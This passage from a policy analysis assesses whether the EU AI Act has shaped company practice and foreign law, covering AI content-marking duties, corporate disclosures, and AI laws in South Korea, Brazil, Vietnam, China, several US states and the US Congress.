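Engler disagreed with *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* about whether a website would tell all its visitors that they were talking to an AI, or only those in Europe. The disclosure rule has applied for only four months, which is too short to settle the question. The adopted Act added another duty that has a better chance of spreading. Companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must put a machine-readable mark in the output, so that software can recognise it as AI-made.

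Gao reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to a separate voluntary code on marking and labelling. OpenAI combines C2PA, which attaches a signed record of a file's origin, with SynthID, a Google-developed tool that hides a watermark in the content itself. The company has extended them to audio and plans to cover text as the standards mature.

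A company can easily limit a chatbot notice to visitors in Europe. But when an American user generates a picture, the company cannot know whether someone will later use it in Europe, and the Act covers foreign providers whose systems' output is used there. Marking all output as AI-generated is therefore safer, and it adds little expense because the same software can mark every file.

Like the safety frameworks, the technology for marking AI-generated content is older than the EU's rule. Adobe, Microsoft and others founded the C2PA coalition in 2021, Google introduced SynthID in 2023, and OpenAI began adding C2PA records to ChatGPT's images in February 2024, not just for European users. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The EU's marking duty may still have encouraged companies to extend these methods to more kinds of content.

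### Hiring tools and medical devices

Companies can prepare for the high-risk rules before they apply, and corporate disclosures give some idea of how many have begun. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), produced with UNESCO, covers the AI policies of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies citing the AI Act, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation called this evidence of a Brussels Effect, though one that was "not yet broad-based".

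Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% referred to the Act, and 47% of the companies that referred to it were based outside the EU. Multiplying these percentages gives roughly 3% of the sample, or about 96 companies. About 34 of these (35%) are American, and more than half of the American companies are in information technology.

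Companies that cite the Act also may not apply it where no law requires them to. Hajdari writes at the start of her article that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal duty to follow it, but later explains that the Act covers foreign companies whose systems are used in the EU. Many of the American companies in the group have a large European business, so the Act probably binds at least part of what they do. A sentence in a governance policy is also not evidence that an employer in Ohio now screens job applicants differently.

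The detailed results fit the 2022 forecast somewhat better than the headline result does. Non-EU companies that cite the Act outperform EU companies on AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. These resemble the fixed-cost measures that Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to extend to other markets. Engler doubted that companies would pay for human oversight where no law required it, and only 12.4% of all the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions. Nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. But comparing non-EU and EU companies does not isolate the Act's influence, because the non-EU companies that cite it are likely to be large multinationals with strong compliance departments.

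Meta, Airbnb, Mastercard and other American companies have listed the AI Act as a business risk in their annual reports to investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act*. A company can give that warning whether it plans to change its products everywhere, change them only in Europe or withdraw them, so the warning isn't evidence that it has applied the rules outside the EU.

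The extra year and the grace period give medical device manufacturers little reason to rush. The 2022 report's "likely" forecast for these products, its most confident, remains untested.

### Products that Europe got late or not at all

The clearest product decisions of recent years went against a Brussels Effect, but the companies did not give the AI Act as their main reason. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from EU users that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

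Also in June 2024, Meta paused the European launch of its Meta AI assistant after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The next month, Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Its specific concern was the GDPR. Meta AI launched in Europe in March 2025 with fewer features than in the US.

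Apple and Meta show that even very large companies will launch elsewhere first, or offer Europeans less, when they dislike a rule. Siegmann and Anderljung had allowed for both responses. The two cases are evidence against the idea that companies will always build to the European standard, but we can learn little from them about the AI Act. Apple objected to sharing its system with competitors, and the Act's duties for high-risk AI include no close equivalent.

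Smaller developers report similar problems. In a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms cited by the FII Institute, nearly 60% of EU and UK developers had faced launch delays, and a third had removed features to comply with regulation. These figures come second-hand from an opinion piece critical of EU regulation, and they don't separate the effects of the AI Act from those of other laws. They also concern only what developers sell in Europe, so they don't show whether any developer changed a product for customers elsewhere.

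*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. It expects the AI Act to have more influence outside the EU, because running separate AI governance systems for different markets may be too complicated and risky. That is plausible for internal procedures such as risk management, but less so for features a company can switch off by region.

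American critics stress the Act's costs. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the Act falls hardest on US companies and could help China catch up. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic. Nagrath also argues that a fine could exceed what a company earns from AI, because the Act sets maximum fines as a share of worldwide revenue. Microsoft, for example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in 2025, compared with about $13 billion a year from AI.

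The maximum fine of 7% of revenue, which would be almost $20 billion for Microsoft, applies only to banned practices. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the maximum is 3%, or about $8.5 billion. These are penalties for breaking the law, and Nagrath does not estimate the cost of complying with it. American companies bear much of the burden because they make most of the sales, but a Chinese or European developer with the same models in the same market would have the same duties. The Brussels Times article and other defenses of the Act reply that market forces alone will not make AI trustworthy, though they concede that badly designed rules can hurt small companies.

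ITIF's market figures are more relevant to the 2022 forecast than its complaint. A handful of American companies dominate the European market and would lose a great deal by leaving it, which is the starting point for any de facto effect. The EU has little leverage over Chinese developers because their chatbots receive only 0.03% of European traffic. Most of them could ignore the Act and lose few sales.

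## Have other governments copied the AI Act?

Several governments have borrowed from the AI Act, but none has copied all of it, and the borrowed parts often come with weak enforcement. A similar law counts as a de jure effect only if the EU helped cause it. The relevant evidence is timing, shared wording or structure, documented references to the EU, and whether other models explain the resemblance equally well. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that an EU proposal can influence other governments long before it becomes law, so timing should be judged from April 2021, when the Act was proposed, rather than 2024, when it became law.

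| Law or bill | Latest status | Best evidence of EU influence | Main rival source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines suspended | Similar sensitive uses and duties | Earlier Korean bills; US rules |
| Brazil's bill 2338/2023 | Passed the Senate in December 2024; still a bill in July 2026 | Risk tiers, bans and rules for general-purpose AI | Brazil's data protection law |
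| Vietnam's AI law | In force since 1 March 2026, with time for existing systems to adapt | Risk tiers and conformity assessment | South Korea's law |
| China's labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Almost none | China's own rules of 2022 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Replaced in 2026 before it applied | "High-risk" systems; separate duties for developers and deployers | US discrimination law |
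| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks like those in the Code of Practice | Companies' own frameworks; an earlier California bill |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | As for California | SB 53 |

### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024, four months after the EU's law entered into force. *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (Ynetnews, 2026) notes that the Korean law took full effect before the EU's, which applies in phases. But the OECD policy database's entry *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes more than four years of legislative discussion, so the Korean debate began before the Commission proposed the EU law in April 2021.

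There is good documentary evidence that the EU influenced South Korea's AI law. The law professor Kyoungjin Choi writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the law drew its concepts and duties from international discussions that included the EU AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) shows that both laws single out hiring, loan decisions, education, medical devices and biometric analysis by the police. Both also require risk management, human oversight and documentation for AI systems used in these areas. According to the 2022 report, these were among the duties that other countries were most likely to borrow.

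Korea's law leaves out much of the AI Act. It bans no uses of AI, requires no CE mark, and its duties for sensitive systems include nothing like the EU's detailed requirements for training data. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), while EU fines can reach 7% of worldwide revenue. According to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, only six of the law's 43 articles impose duties on businesses. Most of the others concern government support for the industry.

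Some details of Korea's law suggest American influence instead. Its extra safety duties apply to advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶, and so does California. Korea's definition of an AI system resembles the EU's, but it also resembles the OECD's, which the EU followed in the final Act. Choi thinks the law combines the EU's emphasis on safety with American deference to companies. Andrew Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, says it follows both the EU's law and Colorado's.

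Companies face little risk of penalties under the Korean law for now. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says the science ministry will generally put off investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The law's first amendment did not change the disputed duties or penalties. In July, MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reported changes to the law's enforcement decree, which dealt with public procurement and support for start-ups.

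South Korea's law probably does show a de jure Brussels Effect, but mostly in its choice of sensitive uses and duties. South Korea did not copy the EU's penalties, which, in the 2022 model, are essential to making companies comply.

### Brazil and Vietnam

Brazil has the best-documented link to the EU. In 2021 its lower house passed a bill that took a sectoral approach and created no new AI regulator. The next year the Senate asked a commission of jurists for a new draft, and Siegmann and Anderljung reported that this commission would explicitly consider the EU's plans. The resulting bill, 2338/2023, is much more like the AI Act than the lower house's bill was. It bans uses such as social scoring, lists high-risk uses, requires impact assessments and adds rules for general-purpose systems.

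This goes somewhat further than the 2022 forecast, which expected the Act's structure to spread less readily than its requirements and cited Brazil as an example. But the bill differs from the Act in places. It would give people affected by high-risk systems broad rights to an explanation and to human review, and make developers pay for copyrighted works used in training. Its maximum fine, 50 million reais or 2% of revenue, follows Brazil's data protection law. The GDPR inspired that law, so some of the EU's influence on the bill may be indirect.

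The bill has moved slowly since the Senate passed it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that the bill was still not law on 30 July. It also found that legislatures in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had not passed bills that would require developers to assess risks.

Vietnam moved faster: its National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect less than three months later. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems and requires providers to mark AI-generated media in a machine-readable way. Earlier drafts had a fourth tier for unacceptable risk, which the final law replaces with a list of prohibited acts. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

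The combination of risk tiers, conformity assessment and a marking duty in Vietnam's law is hard to explain without EU influence. "Risk-based" regulation is a common idea, but conformity assessment comes from product safety law, and few governments would independently choose it for hiring or credit software. Vietnam legislated after South Korea and could have borrowed other European ideas from the Korean law, but that law doesn't require conformity assessment. Vietnam also fits the 2022 report's profile of a likely adopter because it trades heavily with the EU and has much less geopolitical power than the US or China.

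### Where the model did not take hold

Canada came close to an EU-style law. Its government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 and later offered amendments to bring it closer to the EU's AI Act, including duties for general-purpose systems. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. Japan instead passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the law contains no fines. Britain still leaves most decisions to its existing regulators for data, communications, competition and other fields. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* calls this approach "vertical principles-based guidance".

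The wider survey by Schwab and colleagues suggests that these countries are more typical than Vietnam. It covers 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter to AI policy but have no frontier developer. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But just 22% of all the provisions are legally binding. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require model providers to assess systemic risks, and only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models.

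The survey also shows that little of the EU's wording has spread. The idea of "general-purpose AI" as a legal category comes from the AI Act, and 17 of the 20 jurisdictions now define that category or something close to it. But more than two thirds of the 52 definitions don't mention the ability to perform many tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Many instead define "generative AI" by the kind of content it produces. Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the AI Act, which should have made resemblances easier to find, yet they found few binding EU-style duties. The survey doesn't record why legislators chose these provisions.

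### China regulated first

Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to borrow more from the EU than the US would, because China had often done so before. China's rules on AI-generated content fit that prediction poorly. China finalised rules on deepfakes and similar content in 2022, and its labelling measures of September 2025 require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The EU's 2021 proposal required disclosure of deepfakes but no machine-readable marks, and the duty to add them did not apply until August 2026.

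The timing makes EU influence on these rules unlikely. Siegmann and Anderljung thought California's chatbot law might have influenced part of the Chinese draft, though they found no evidence that it did.

China has continued to regulate one technology at a time, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. The government listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the plan for 2025. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* suggests that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models rivalled American ones in early 2025, made China more confident and less interested in working with others on regulation. Chinese officials may still study the AI Act, but it has had little visible influence on the rules they have adopted.

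### The American states

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the American law most similar to the EU's high-risk rules. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and it divided duties between developers and deployers, as the EU does. Both had to manage risks, and deployers had to carry out impact assessments. The legislature passed it two months after the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act.

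The EU probably influenced the categories in Colorado's law more than the substance. The law had a more American purpose, preventing algorithmic discrimination, so it built on civil rights law and required no conformity assessment before sale. It also encouraged companies to follow the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to apply from January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected EU-style rules to enter the US through the states. Colorado did pass such a law, but replaced it before any company had to comply.

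California's SB 53 covers many of the same models as the EU's rules on systemic risk. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The EU sets a lower compute threshold and a far higher maximum fine than California's $1 million per violation, and it also imposes duties on copyright and training data. California requires more public disclosure, since the EU's Code of Practice lets companies give their full frameworks to the AI Office without publishing them.

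California's law shares little language with the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found no direct EU counterpart to California's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and found that the two laws divide harms into different categories.

In February 2024 a California senator, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans. The governor vetoed it that September, and Wiener followed it with SB 53. By then several companies had written safety frameworks of their own, and 16 had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them. California and the EU's Code both turned this existing practice into a legal expectation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. Such a consensus can produce similar laws without either government copying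 the other.

The one clear connection to Europe is that OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with the state's requirements. This resembles the de facto channel, in which companies that already follow EU rules lobby for the same rules elsewhere so that their competitors must follow them too. But OpenAI's aim was to avoid a second set of duties for itself.

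The influence on New York's RAISE Act is clearer, and it came from California. The New York legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53.

### Washington against the states, and against Brussels

The US federal government spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

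In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override made it worse than nothing. He also wrote that the White House's attitude to AI risk changed markedly after April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities.

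In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk frameworks, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

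Companies lobbied for a federal law once the states had acted, as Siegmann and Anderljung predicted, but the two had expected companies to ask for something similar to the state rules. Anthropic circulated a draft that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

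The Trump administration also pressed the EU to loosen its own rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* attributes the Commission's early thoughts of a pause to this pressure and to complaints from European companies and politicians.

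It is unclear how much American pressure contributed to the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed it days before Lutnick made his offer, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay in July. The missing technical standards were also an obstacle. But the 2022 forecast focused on the EU's influence on other countries and gave little attention to the chance that a foreign government might persuade the EU to weaken or delay the rules before they could spread.

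### Could American law become stricter?

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would go well beyond the state laws. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
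- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities.

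The MONITOR and SAFE AI acts would regulate frontier models more strictly than EU law does. The Commission can make a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the AI Act neither requires official approval before release nor limits the speed of progress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, American practice may be stricter in this respect than American statutes.

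The prediction that US law would stay laxer has therefore held so far, but it looks much less secure than in 2022. Congress has passed none of these bills, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. The bills also concern a narrow set of very powerful models. Even if Congress passed all three, the EU would still have much broader rules for hiring, credit and policing. The most likely challenge to the forecast is that US law becomes stricter on frontier models while EU law remains stricter on everyday uses.

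The proposals also draw little from EU law. The AI Act contains no precedent for putting inspectors inside companies or limiting the pace of development, and the change in mood that Bullock describes came after people saw what a new American AI model could do. If European regulators later adopted similar rules, that would be the Washington Effect that Siegmann and Anderljung thought unlikely.

### Treaties and standards

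The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It is the only binding international treaty on AI, and the EU, the US and Britain were among the first to sign. Eleven countries from outside the Council helped negotiate it, including five in Latin America but none in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

The EU had wanted the treaty to follow the AI Act, but the negotiators agreed on much looser terms. The convention requires governments to assess the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains no list of high-risk uses and no conformity assessment, and it lets each country decide how to deal with private companies. Its definition of AI comes from the OECD. It also sets no duties specifically for general-purpose models, as Schwab and colleagues point out. A country can therefore join without adopting anything distinctive to the AI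 Act.

Technical standards could carry more detail, since they specify what a duty such as "robustness" means for engineers in practice. Siegmann and Anderljung saw American and Chinese competition as an obstacle to EU influence at ISO. They also thought the EU's unusually strict preferences might be outvoted if members decided by majority.

So far, much of the influence on AI standards has run from international bodies to Europe. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have adopted several ISO standards, including the one on AI terminology. But they did not think ISO's main standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was enough for the AI Act, because it helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. They therefore began writing their own quality management standard.

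That standard could eventually influence ISO, as EMAS did in the 1990s. But the European standards for high-risk systems are late, and Schwab and colleagues found that none yet exists for general-purpose models. Companies and governments that want a detailed standard today are more likely to use ISO's.
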